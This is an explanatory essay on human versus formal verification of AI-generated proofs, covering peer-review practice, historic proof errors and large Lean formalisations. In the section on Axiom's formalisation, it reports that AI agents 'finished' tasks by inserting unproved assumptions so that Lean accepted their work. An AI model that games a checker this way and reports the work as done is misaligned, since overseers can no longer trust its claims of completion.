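# Whether human verification should be the final arbiter of AI solutions to open mathematical problems

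## What "final arbiter" means for a mathematical proof

For most of the history of mathematics, people judged claimed proofs by reading them. AI systems now solve problems that had been open for decades, and their output ranges from ordinary papers to files that nobody could read through. On 2 December 2026, the AI company Anthropic posted a solution by its model Claude to the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces. The solution is five pages long (Antipov, 2026, *5 страниц против столетия исследований*), and a specialist can read it in days. Twelve days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem in number theory. He found the proof with Claude and published it as 17 million lines of computer code, with no paper.

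### Written proofs and formal proofs

A proof is an argument that a statement must hold, given a few starting assumptions (axioms) and agreed rules for deriving one statement from others. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is a standard example. Multiplying together the primes in any finite list and adding one gives a number that leaves a remainder of one when divided by any prime on the list. That number must have a prime factor, which therefore can't be on the list. Anyone who accepts these steps has to accept the conclusion for every possible list, which checking examples could never establish.

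An open problem is a precisely stated question with no accepted proof or disproof. Bernhard Riemann posed one such question, the Riemann hypothesis, in 1859. It says that every nontrivial zero of the Riemann zeta function has real part one half, which amounts to the tightest possible control on how the primes are spread among the whole numbers. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute ranks the hypothesis as the most classical and compelling of the problems for which the institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Famous problems also attract wrong answers. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), Terence Tao, a UCLA mathematician and Fields Medalist, remarks that every mathematician with a public email address knows the steady stream of purported proofs of the Riemann hypothesis. He uses this example to show why solving problems was never a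 sufficient goal without checking the solutions.

Euclid's argument as told above is a written proof, in ordinary mathematical prose meant for people, and it leaves out some steps. For example, it uses the fact that the new number has a prime factor without explaining why. A reader who doubts this can ask, and the answer is another short argument, that the smallest divisor greater than one has to be prime. The reader can question that too, and so on down to the axioms. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, attribute the unusual degree of agreement among mathematicians to this right to demand more detail. Their example is Edward Nelson, who claimed in 2011 that the Peano axioms, the usual basis for whole-number arithmetic, contradict each other. Hardly anyone expected him to be right. Critics pointed out a subtle flaw, and Nelson recognized it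 and withdrew the claim. But authors seldom spell out their arguments in that much detail, and Klowden and Tao add that both minor and major mistakes are common in the literature.

A formal proof sets out every logical step of an argument in an exact language, so that software can check each one against the axioms and rules. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, notes that a person could in theory do this checking by hand, but the number of steps makes it a job for a computer. *The Mathematicians Who Bet Their Careers on a Microsoft Side Project* borrows a comparison from Hartnett's book on the subject, in which a chalkboard proof is a sketch between people who trust each other, while a formal proof leaves so little out that a machine with no judgement can check it.

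People write and check formal proofs in software called proof assistants. Lean, which is also a programming language, is the most popular among mathematicians, and Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives its library, Mathlib, as the main reason for using it. Mathlib is a large collection of definitions and theorems that human experts have reviewed, so users rarely have to start from the axioms. A small program inside Lean, the kernel, determines whether a proof is valid. Users have to trust the kernel, but faults elsewhere in Lean do no harm as long as the kernel rejects bad proofs. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), points out in *Lean* that users can also export a proof and check it with a separately written program, called an independent checker. This is useful because a kernel can contain a soundness bug, a fault that lets it accept a proof of something false. In *Lean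 Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) reports that AI agents turned out to be very good at finding weaknesses in Lean's kernel, and that Lean has come with four additional checkers since October 2026.

Until recently, formal proofs were little used because they took so much work to write. In March 2026, Klowden and Tao estimated that writing a formal proof took five to ten times as much work as writing the ordinary proof. Autoformalisation, the translation of written mathematics into a formal language by AI, has reduced that work. By September, Anthropic had reported that Claude formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, a job that mathematicians had expected to take years. The code ran to 13 million lines, more than five times the size of Mathlib. Some specialists don't want to rush into using this new capacity. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad,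 Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large coordinated effort but think a badly run one would probably do lasting damage.

The order of human and formal checking has changed, along with the cost. The four-colour theorem, which says that four colours suffice for any map, received a computer-assisted proof in 1976 and a formal one only in 2005. By then, mathematicians had almost universally accepted the result, according to Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*. With the Riemann hypothesis, the formal check came first, and people have yet to read the argument.

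### Four things that "verified" can mean

Someone who calls a mathematical result verified may mean that the theorem is true, that the argument offered for it is valid, that experts understand why the argument works, or that the community has recorded the result and credited somebody with it. For a good short paper by a known author, these four questions used to be settled more or less together, so people had little reason to distinguish them.

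A theorem can be true even if a particular proof of it is invalid. On the day of Alpöge's release, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of a general form of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) records that about eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems in the draft, which they had found with the help of AI models. Alpöge's proof has passed full machine checking, so the Riemann hypothesis is true, but that does not repair any gap in Masullo's draft. No judge can determine truth directly in a case like this. Referees and software examine an argument, and if it is valid, the theorem is true.

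An argument can also be valid without anyone understanding it. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified Alpöge's statement and proof as correct within a day of the release and left it to mathematicians to explain the new ideas. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a prominent advocate of formal proof, told The Register that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the remark as a good description of a strange situation. Unlike validity, understanding comes in degrees. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, announced three AI-assisted results together and ordered them by how "digested" they were. A human-readable proof about the Euler equations of fluid flow, which also had a Lean version, came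 first, and the Riemann code came last.

Recording a result and giving credit for it take the longest. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao describes a chain of stages: generating a solution, verifying it, explaining it, winning acceptance for it, and finally what he calls canonicalisation, when the result enters the textbooks with "its right proof rather than its first proof". He thinks the last stage is the most valuable and the one AI can speed up least. The Clay Mathematics Institute called the Riemann announcement a moment of enormous historic significance, but it defended the unhurried pace of its evaluation and announced no award. In the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 刘 (2026), in *黎曼猜想证明获认证*, cautioned readers that a formal check is not refereeing, in which experts read a submitted paper and advise a journal whether to publish it. Even the five-page paper on invariant subspaces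 had not been through refereeing in its first days. Go Check Yourself, in *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), ran the accompanying Lean proof through three separate checkers, all of which accepted it, and listed journal review as pending.

The same judge need not decide all four. A program can check whether each step follows, and so can a referee, though less reliably. Only mathematicians can report whether they understand a proof. Journals and prize committees assign credit under their own rules. Their decisions don't affect whether the proof is valid, and a proof checker can't make those decisions for them.

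### Three jobs inside "human verification"

"Human verification" covers several jobs. A referee checks a paper's steps, checks that the theorem is the one people wanted proved, and tries to understand the argument, usually all in the same reading. With a formal proof, different people can do these jobs, and a computer can check the steps.

Checking steps is the job that software can take over most completely, and people do it less thoroughly than outsiders might suppose. Klowden and Tao observe that papers in some fields now routinely exceed a hundred pages, and that referees do not always check them line by line unless the result is a major one. Readers rely instead on what Klowden and Tao call smell, an experienced mathematician's early sense of whether an argument is likely to hold up. AI-written papers have made the shortage of checkers worse. Tao cites a website that collects the problems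 of the mathematician Paul Erdős, where dozens of AI-generated proofs have accumulated. Many are probably correct, but experts have not volunteered to vouch for a substantial number of them, and some of the people who submitted them have said they are not qualified to do so.

Checking the statement is harder to delegate, because the code does not record what mathematicians mean by a conjecture. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is three or more. A formal statement (the theorem as written in the proof assistant's language, apart from its proof) might make the same claim about all "natural numbers" a, b and c, and Lean would process it without an error. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and is not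 Fermat's. Any mathematician who knows Lean would catch this mistake, but longer statements leave more room for such errors. Tao (2026), introducing a public registry of Lean results in *Palomar*, separated three tests that a repository must pass: the proofs must get through Lean's checking, they must not rely on cheats such as added axioms, and the formal statements must match in meaning what the authors say they have proved. Software can run the first two tests, but the third needs a reader, or some other judge of what the statements were supposed to say. People did this work for the Riemann hypothesis before there was any proof to check, when Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, produced a formal statement of it for Mathlib.

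Understanding is the vaguest of the jobs. Klowden and Tao, following the geometer William Thurston, describe it as grasping how the assumptions lead to the conclusion, including which parts of the argument are crucial, which are new, and which are routine. Understanding a written proof is also partly evidence that the proof is valid, so someone who gives up understanding loses a check. One misplaced sign can invalidate a long calculation, but a reader who sees the overall strategy can judge whether the damage is local and likely to be reparable. No single person has to understand the whole proof. Buzzard told Live Science that there are papers with 20 authors, each of whom understands a part, and that "nobody understands the whole thing". Many mathematicians also hold that understanding was always the goal. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, reports a widespread feeling that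 proofs served as a proxy for understanding, and that the proxy loses value once machines can produce proofs without it.

### When verdicts conflict

The final arbiter is the person, group or procedure whose verdict stands when verdicts on a claimed proof conflict. The role has no effect while referees, software and prize committees all agree. It matters when, for example, an expert rejects a step in a paper but a proof assistant's kernel accepts a formal version of the same theorem, or when the kernel accepts a file that an independent checker rejects. It also matters when every program accepts the proof but a number theorist objects that the formal statement differs from the conjecture. A verdict is final if the procedure allows no further appeal, although new evidence may still show that it was wrong.

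Mathematics has long had little need for a final arbiter, because disputes tended to end as Nelson's did, when one side was shown the flaw and conceded. This depends on the author understanding the argument well enough to defend it or give it up. When the person submitting an AI's proof cannot judge it, as with some of the Erdős submissions, the dispute has to end some other way.

There are three main positions on how a solution should be judged. Under the first, a solution counts as established once qualified mathematicians have examined and accepted it, and a machine check is evidence for them to weigh. Under the second, the formal check determines correctness and people decide everything else, including whether the formal statement is the intended one, whether mathematicians can learn anything from the argument, and who should get the credit. Under the third, no single judge is final,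 and confidence comes from several independent checks, human and mechanical, that are unlikely to fail in the same way.

Institutions and authors combine these meanings. The Clay Mathematics Institute speaks of a "required state of rigorous human understanding", which makes people the last check for its own purposes, but it does not dispute the formal check. Tao describes a formally verified proof as one whose correctness no longer depends on its author's reputation or diligence, but says in the same essay that human referees cannot be removed from publication. De Moura recommends running two checkers built with different programming tools because the same fault is very unlikely to occur in both. This applies the reasoning behind several independent checks to software alone.

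People can read the five-page paper and the checkers have passed it, so the choice between the positions makes little practical difference there. The choice matters a great deal for the 17 million lines, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks is probably more Lean code than humans have ever written. Someone who holds that people decide must either wait for an argument people can follow or let mathematicians accept the theorem based on checks they did not perform themselves.

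## How human referees judge a proof

Mathematicians already accept most of the theorems they use because other people have checked them. *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics* (Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove, 2010) describes some mathematicians who re-prove even classical results before relying on them, and many others who use published theorems without checking the proofs. A paper that cites a published theorem is only as sound as the refereeing of the paper that proved it and of the earlier papers that proof relies on. The case for making people the final arbiter therefore depends partly on how referees judge proofs.

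Few researchers have studied how referees judge proofs. For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2023) interviewed 87 journal editors and eight people who worked for publishers, and collected about 100 referee reports. The earlier studies he lists are much smaller. Most of the editors worked for highly ranked journals, and many of them thought refereeing was more careful there, so his findings may make the system as a whole look better than it is.

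### The editor's filter and the choice of referee

An editor first decides whether a paper deserves a referee's time. *Judging Importance before Checking Correctness* (Greiffenhagen, 2023), a companion article on the same interviews, quotes one editor who personally rejected 70 or 80 percent of submissions and another who rejected only 5 percent. At top journals, the editor then asks one or more senior mathematicians for a "quick opinion" on whether the results would justify publication if the proofs were correct. This practice spread in the early 2000s as submissions grew. One editor expected the expert to spend one to five minutes on it. Journals mostly reject papers for not being interesting enough, so a rejection from a good journal is usually no evidence that a proof is wrong.

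The editor looks for someone to check the proof only after receiving a favourable quick opinion. The checker is often a younger mathematician, who has more time and may learn something from the work. Specialised papers may have very few candidates, and one editor thought that in some cases perhaps five people in the world could read through all the details. At some journals, editors put a paper's chances of acceptance at this stage at 80 to 90 percent.

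A single referee usually checks a proof. Editors told Greiffenhagen that checking takes too much effort to duplicate. Retraction Watch's *Most editors at math journal resign over multiple reviews* (2026) reports that 23 of the 31 board members of *Communications in Algebra* signed a resignation letter in March 2026, after the publisher removed the top editor and introduced multiple reviews. In the letter, they argued that doubling the number of reviews would either exhaust the supply of willing referees or badly lower the quality of their work (Communications in Algebra editorial board members, 2026). They said that only the highest-tier journals regularly use more than one full review.

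### What referees read and what they skip

The same letter says that refereeing in mathematics often involves a painstaking line-by-line check, but not all editors expect one. In March 2009, Geist and colleagues sent a short questionnaire to 27 journal editors and received 13 replies. Eleven editors answered the question about proofs. Six wanted referees to check all of them in detail, though one of the six was happy with a referee who checked some, and the other five wanted referees to check some. The editors estimated that, on average, 52 percent of referees did a good job of checking correctness, with estimates of 61 percent at top journals and about 43 percent at middling ones. These figures are rough because they rest on the impressions of 13 people, but those people rely on referees' reports, and they thought that nearly half of referees did not check well.

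Many of Greiffenhagen's interviewees said that reading line by line is the wrong way to check a paper, because the reader loses sight of the overall argument. They look first for the structure, and then for the step where the difficulty has to be. One described opening a 70-page paper at page 37 because they had worked on the problem before and knew where the hard part must come. Referees also slow down when a result looks too strong for the methods used, or when the level of detail suddenly drops. They skip steps they believe they could carry out themselves. One referee of a 34-page paper read the first part very carefully, found it excellent, and simply believed the second part because it was plausible.

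Greiffenhagen summarises two smaller studies with similar findings. Line Edslev Andersen interviewed seven mathematicians and found that referees compare a paper's results with what they already know, and typically check in detail only what looks surprising or suspicious. Mejia-Ramos and Weber surveyed 54 mathematicians and found that they disagreed about whether to check every detail and whether to trust certain authors.

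This is a sensible way to use limited time. Greiffenhagen's interviewees spent eight to ten hours on an average paper, though one remembered spending about six weeks on nothing else. But the method is weakest on steps that look routine, and authors' mistakes tend to be in those steps, because authors recheck the steps they doubt.

Referees also take account of who wrote the paper, since they usually know the author's name. They tend to read papers by established mathematicians less closely than those by new PhDs, but pay more attention when an established author moves into an unfamiliar area. One editor said the process would break down if every paper had to meet the standard applied to a new PhD's work. Editors can accept this uneven scrutiny because they hold the author primarily responsible for correctness. One of them put the author's share at 100 percent and the referee's at 85. The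 arrangement depends on the author being able to vouch for the proof, and people who submit an AI's work can't always do that.

### The report, and what happens when the referee is not convinced

Some referees certify in their reports that everything in the paper is correct. Others say they did not check everything but are comfortable with the overall structure. An editor who has held a paper for many months may publish it after a thin report, because getting another would take a long time. Journals don't publish the reports, so, as Geist and colleagues point out, readers can't tell how thoroughly a given paper was checked.

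Referees rarely find a mistake that destroys a proof. Much more often they find a gap, a step they can't follow from what the author has written. If the step is routine, the author can fill it in with a few lines. The objection may also be the referee's own lapse. One referee wrote in the second round of review that they were no longer sure why they had objected. Sometimes the author tries to fill the gap and discovers that the argument fails there, or that the repair forces changes throughout the paper.

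Occasionally the referee can't point to an error and the author can't resolve the referee's doubt. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees spent several weeks on a paper with a colleague. They did not think it was correct, but they could not find a mistake. Another editor asked for quick opinions on a paper and got no replies. Someone at a party later explained that people in the field doubted the result but had not yet found anything wrong with it.

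The editor then decides whether to publish, and can overrule the more thorough reader. Geist and colleagues describe how this happened in the 1950s with a famous theorem of mathematical economics by Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu. The associate editor chose a mathematician, Cecil Phipps, to check the mathematics thoroughly, and Phipps strongly objected to publication. The editors accepted the paper anyway, though their decision did not answer his objections. They had one other report, a few lines long with four typographical corrections, and detailed comments from the associate editor, who had decided not to check the mathematics thoroughly. Economists accepted the theorem very quickly.

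Such conflicts may be less common in mathematics than elsewhere. Geist and colleagues measured how often referees agree, using a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. They studied conferences because journals that use a single referee can't provide such data. One purely mathematical conference scored 0.78, and seven in theoretical computer science, where the main results are also theorems, scored between 0.20 and 0.56. Two neuroscience journals and two information-science conferences averaged 0.13. The researchers took this as a sign, though not proof, that judgements in deductive fields are more objective. However, the referees were recommending whether to accept or reject papers, so the scores reflect their views about a paper's interest as well as its correctness. Two referees who missed the same error would also count as agreeing.

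### How a theorem comes to be believed

If refereeing is this selective, it can't fully explain why mathematicians are so confident in established theorems. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) offered an explanation in which referees play only a small part. The three computer scientists were arguing against a movement to prove programs correct by formal logic. Its supporters took mathematics as their model, but De Millo and colleagues replied that mathematicians don't gain confidence in theorems through formal logic.

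De Millo and colleagues describe a proof as a message. Its author first explains it to colleagues at a blackboard, and reconsiders if nobody finds it believable. If they do, the author circulates a draft and then submits a polished version to a journal for refereeing. Most of the process happens after refereeing. Readers who believe the proof restate it in their own terms, which produces new versions of the theorem and new proofs. By 1979, mathematicians had more than fifty proofs of Gauss's law of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about remainders of square numbers. Other mathematicians generalise the theorem or use it as a step in longer proofs, and confidence grows if no contradiction appears. It grows further when the ideas work in another field. Their example is forcing, a technique from set theory. When Paul Cohen relied on it in a 1964 proof, hardly anyone understood the argument. Other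 researchers then reinterpreted the technique in algebraic terms and found their generalisations useful, and graduate students now study it routinely.

The account helps explain why the editors told Greiffenhagen that publication doesn't certify a proof as correct and that the community would eventually find the mistakes in important papers. It also implies that people will struggle to believe a proof nobody can retell. De Millo and colleagues drew that conclusion about formal verifications of programs, which they thought people could only believe blindly or not at all. The argument has annoyed readers for decades. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach*, recalls that a colleague made the complaint in the post's title when the computer scientist Harry Lewis was including the paper in a book of classics.

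The social process can also take a long time to resolve a direct conflict. De Millo and colleagues describe two teams of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results about the same homotopy group, an algebraic object that records features of a shape. The teams exchanged proofs, and neither could find an error in the other's work, though both had every reason to look for one. A third team then produced another proof that supported the American result, and the Japanese team withdrew to reconsider, although no one had yet found the mistake.

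### Three failures and how people found them

In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem. It stood for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. Because the theorem is true, no map could have contradicted Kempe's conclusion, so the only way to find the flaw was to check his argument.

The refereeing of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was unusually thorough. Wiles announced the proof in Cambridge in 1993, after seven years of nearly solitary work, and newspapers reported the problem solved. Greiffenhagen, drawing on Simon Singh's history of the problem, recounts that two referees then spent a whole summer on the manuscript and emailed Wiles questions every day. Wiles answered most of them easily, but he could not answer one from Nick Katz, which exposed a fundamental flaw. Katz had missed the flaw when he attended Wiles's earlier lecture course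 on the proof. According to Live Science, the repair took Wiles another year. Very few papers receive this much attention, and the referees depended on an author who could explain what each step was supposed to do.

Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields Medalist who worked in algebraic geometry, described two of his own errors in *Univalent Foundations*, a 2014 lecture at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The first was in a paper he wrote in 1992 and 1993. From 1993, several groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and used it in their research, but none noticed that the proof of a key lemma was wrong. Voevodsky found the error himself in 1999 or 2000 while lecturing on the material, with Pierre Deligne taking notes and checking every step. The lemma could not be saved as stated, but a weaker and more complicated one was enough for all the applications. He published the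 correction in 2006.

This case counts against the more optimistic reading of De Millo and colleagues. Mathematicians had read, retold and reused the paper for about six years, and the lemma's consequences caused no trouble because they were true. Using a result tests its consequences, so a bad proof can go undetected if they happen to hold.

The second error lasted longer. Around 1990, Voevodsky and Michael Kapranov published what they believed was a proof of Alexander Grothendieck's idea connecting two classes of objects, ∞-groupoids and homotopy types. In October 1998, Carlos Simpson posted an argument implying that their main result was false. He had a counterexample but could not show where their proof went wrong, so the mistake might have been in either paper. Kapranov and Voevodsky had already considered a similar criticism and convinced each other that it did not apply. Voevodsky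 remained sure that they were right until the autumn of 2013. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Publications* list for Voevodsky now carries a warning that Simpson showed the theorem to be false.

Voevodsky blamed the delay partly on reputation. Other researchers had doubts and stopped using the result, which limited the damage, but nobody openly challenged its authors. He drew a similar lesson from the lemma, saying that a trusted author's technical argument is "hardly ever checked in detail" if it resembles arguments known to be correct. The experience frightened him, and he concluded that the only real long-term solution was to have computers check mathematical reasoning.

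### How many published proofs are wrong

Nobody knows how common errors are in published mathematics. The figure quoted most often is 50 percent, which comes from a remark by a former editor of *Mathematical Reviews* to Philip Davis. Davis reported it in 1972 and said the editor was speaking somewhat in jest. Greiffenhagen also mentions a 1935 catalogue in which Maurice Lecat listed 500 published errors by 330 mathematicians. The list shows that errors are common enough to collect, but it gives no error rate without the number of papers Lecat examined.

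The mathematician Melvyn Nathanson, quoted by Geist and colleagues, thought that most papers in most refereed journals are not really refereed, and said that he often found mistakes when reading journal articles. Most of Greiffenhagen's editors thought that serious mistakes were rare. Both opinions could be right if most mistakes are small and easy to repair, but nobody has the data to show that they are. Known errors are also a biased sample, because people, often the authors themselves, usually find them while trying to use a result or prove it another way. Errors in papers nobody reads can remain indefinitely. A proper estimate would require experts to draw published papers at random and check every step, which would take weeks or months for some papers.

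### What a referee's approval is worth

The value of a referee's approval depends on these missing rates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a referee passes 95 percent of correct proofs and 30 percent of flawed ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 submissions when 90 percent are correct and when only 30 percent are.

| | 90% of submissions correct | 30% of submissions correct |
|---|---|---|
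| Correct proofs submitted | 900 | 300 |
| Flawed proofs submitted | 100 | 700 |
| Correct proofs that pass | 855 | 285 |
| Flawed proofs that pass | 30 | 210 |
| Share of passed proofs that are correct | 97% | 58% |

The referee is equally careful in both columns, but approval makes a proof very likely to be right in the first and only slightly more likely to be right than wrong in the second. Experienced mathematicians allow for this by reading new authors more closely. For the same reason, refereeing that worked well for papers by trained specialists may work badly for submissions with a much higher share of wrong proofs, even if the referees don't change.

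In the 30 percent case, a second referee with the same error rates leaves about 271 correct proofs and 63 flawed ones, raising confidence that an accepted proof is correct from 58 to about 81 percent. *The role of testimony in mathematics* (2020) gives a reason to expect such gains: experts with different background knowledge and preferences check a proof in different ways, so each one who finds no error makes a substantial error less likely.

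But the 81 percent holds only if the second referee is as likely to catch a flaw the first one missed as any other flaw. The flaws the first referee missed will tend to be harder to see. If the second referee misses 80 percent of them, again an invented figure, confidence rises only to about 62 percent.

A fluent wrong proof makes this worse, because referees use the quality of the writing to decide where to look and even whether to continue. Rowland's *How to referee a math paper* advises referees to stop reading and recommend rejection once it is clear that the paper is not polished enough. Terence Tao told Live Science that such cues used to work because a terrible mathematician would also be a terrible mathematical writer and would emphasise the wrong things, but that AI "has broken that signal". If a flawed argument is well organised and its bad step looks routine, every referee who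 reads for trouble spots is likely to pass over that step. A second referee is more useful if they work differently, for example by rebuilding the key step without looking at the text or by testing the theorem against a difficult case. Simpson's counterexample was a check of the latter kind, and it did not require him to find the faulty line.

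## Proofs too long or too obscure for their referees

Mathematicians eventually found Kempe's and Wiles's errors. With several famous results since the 1970s, however, referees worked for years without finding a fatal error and still couldn't say that the proof was right, or experts disagreed and neither side gave way. Most of these results now have formal proofs.

### The four-colour theorem

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem at the University of Illinois in 1976, using the same strategy as Kempe. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest of them. They drew up a list of small arrangements of countries, at least one of which must appear in that map, and then showed that none of them can. If one did, replacing it with something simpler would give a smaller map, which four colours would be enough to colour, and that colouring would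 extend to the original. The smallest five-colour map therefore can't exist.

Kempe's list was very short, and his argument broke down for a country with five neighbours. Appel and Haken needed a far longer list. Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, give its length as 1,936 arrangements and say that verifying them took thousands of hours of computing. They report that mathematicians at the time worried that the programs might contain hidden bugs, and questioned what a mathematical truth was worth if nobody could see why it held. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the theorem meant changing the concept of proof.

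The worry about bugs was partly misdirected, because the part that people had checked by hand also contained errors. That part was the argument that the list was complete, which depended on hundreds of pages of diagrams. Ulrich Schmidt, a master's student in Aachen, went through about 40 percent of it and reported a significant error in 1981. Appel and Haken corrected that error and several others in a book in 1989. A few years later, Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas set out to verify the whole proof but soon gave up. They found it easier to write a new one, which used the same strategy with 633 arrangements and still needed a computer.

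In 2005, Georges Gonthier, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, completed a formal proof based on this shorter version, using the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq). His proof covers both the hand argument and the computer's cases, so readers have to trust Coq's kernel instead of a long reading by tired people and a program written for this one problem. The kernel is much smaller, and many other projects also depend on it.

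### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611, Johannes Kepler proposed that equal spheres cannot be packed more densely than in the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74 percent of space. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, part of which was by his student Samuel Ferguson. Hales reduced the problem from infinite packings to a single sphere and its near neighbours. That left about 5,000 candidate arrangements, which computer programs eliminated by solving roughly 100,000 optimisation problems. The proof consisted of about 300 pages of text and about three gigabytes of programs and data.

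The *Annals of Mathematics* recruited a panel of twelve referees for Hales's paper, led by the Hungarian geometer Gábor Fejes Tóth, where an ordinary submission gets one. After about four years, the panel reported that it was 99 percent certain the proof was correct, but that it couldn't certify all the computer calculations and had no energy left to continue. The 99 percent was an impression the referees formed after everything they managed to check turned out to be right. They had no specific objection, so Hales couldn't settle the matter by repairing a gap, as Wiles had. The journal published the paper in 2005, and its editors adopted a policy on computer-assisted proofs.

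Hales had already decided to write a formal proof. The project, called Flyspeck, began in 2003 and finished in 2014. Hales estimates that it took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. According to Yu and Jia, those lines expand into hundreds of millions of elementary steps when the kernel checks them. Hales and his collaborators also found mistakes in the original text and published a list of corrections. No editor could have asked volunteers for 20 years of work on a referee's report. Even a willing panel would have had to start again for the next person with doubts, whereas a computer can rerun the check.

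### The classification of finite simple groups

The difficulty with the classification of finite simple groups was that hardly anyone knew the whole proof. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Performing two in a row always gives a transformation in the collection, and so does reversing one. Finite groups break down into simple groups, rather as whole numbers break down into primes. According to the classification, every finite simple group belongs to one of a few kinds of infinite family or is one of 26 exceptions. The largest exception, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements. Constructing these groups was hard, but most of the proof shows that there are no others.

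About a hundred mathematicians wrote the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, in more than 500 articles. Scientific American put its length at 15,000 pages in 2015, though some people put it closer to 10,000. Daniel Gorenstein, who had drawn up the plan for the proof, declared it finished in the early 1980s, but an 800-page manuscript about the "quasithin" groups turned out to be incomplete. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled that gap only in 2004, in a work of 1,221 pages. For about twenty years, mathematicians had been citing a theorem whose proof had a gap that specialists knew about but others might not have. Ronald Solomon, who spent his career on the proof, told Scientific American that most people treated the theorem as a black box.

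Each article had its own readers, but nobody refereed the whole proof. Solomon said he didn't know that anyone had read everything. He, Aschbacher, Smith and Richard Lyons were possibly the only living people who understood the proof, and in 2015 they were between 66 and 71. "We could die, or we could retire, or we could forget," Smith said. Gorenstein, Lyons and Solomon had started a "second-generation" proof to preserve the argument in 3,000 or 4,000 organised pages. The first volume came out in 1994, and by 2015 just over half the planned volumes were published or close to publication. Recruiting successors was difficult because younger mathematicians considered the classification finished and preferred to work on something new, so the proof could lose its readers even if nobody ever found a fault in it.

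Formalising the whole classification by hand was impractical. Knies reports in *Theorem Proof Gains Acclaim* that Gonthier's project took more than six years to formalise a single component, the Feit–Thompson theorem, whose original paper was 255 pages long. At that rate, the same team would have needed about 350 years for 15,000 pages, though this estimate is crude because later work can reuse earlier libraries. AI quickly changed this. In August 2026, *FormaTheoria* (2026) presented Lean proofs of several theorems on which the classification relies, including Feit–Thompson.

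On 26 October, the AI company Axiom released a formal proof of the entire classification. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce about 43.1 million lines of Lean. The classification has therefore passed full machine checking and is proved. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 715 papers and books behind the formal version, which follows the original proof rather than the second-generation one. Outside mathematicians can still check whether its definitions match those in the literature.

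The fullest account of the work is 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026). Axiom split the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 tasks, which the agents claimed, passing unproved prerequisites to one another. Early on, agents often "finished" a task by adding an assumption that nobody had proved. Lean accepted the results because they followed from the assumption, and Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines built on them. On 10 October the agents finished proving that the Monster is simple. Three days later, dozens of agents were still writing code, but the team completed only one milestone all day, because the remaining tasks were too large for anyone to tell how much progress the new code represented. Axiom broke the tasks into smaller ones and made the agents explain how the pieces would fit together.

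### The flaw in the published classification

Translating the literature into Lean exposed hundreds of problems. Most were minor, such as misprints, errors in tables and missing assumptions. Axiom considered 34 noteworthy, and Самойлова (2026), in *ИИ-агенты Axiom Math формализовали доказательство самой длинной теоремы в истории математики*, notes that some published statements had counterexamples. One such statement was a lemma in the work that had filled the quasithin gap. Aschbacher and Smith had stated that two quantities were equal, but the agents found a small group for which one is 1 and the other is 2. Weakening the equation to an inequality fixed the lemma, but later steps had used the equation, so the team had to extend an earlier argument to cover the affected cases.

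The most serious problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) gives the definitions. A normal subgroup of a finite group G is a smaller group inside G that can be used to break G into pieces, and O(G) is the largest normal subgroup with an odd number of elements. An involution is an element t, other than the identity, that gives the identity when applied twice. Its centraliser C(t) consists of the elements of G that commute with t. The group is unbalanced if, for some involution t, O(C(t)) does not lie inside O(G). The theorem classifies the unbalanced groups, which lets mathematicians work out what a whole group must be from the structure around one involution.

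The agents were following a proof that John Walter published in 1986. At a key point, Walter assumed that a particular operation on groups from a certain family always led to simple groups in the same family. The agents found a counterexample that starts from PSL₂(49), the group of two-by-two matrices with determinant 1 and entries from a number system with 49 elements, where a matrix and its negative count as the same. Raising every number in that system to the seventh power is a symmetry of the system. This symmetry acts as an involution, because applying it twice changes nothing, and it fixes exactly seven numbers. The matrices it fixes therefore include a copy of PSL₂(7), the same construction with seven numbers in place of 49. Walter's family excluded PSL₂(7), so his step fails.

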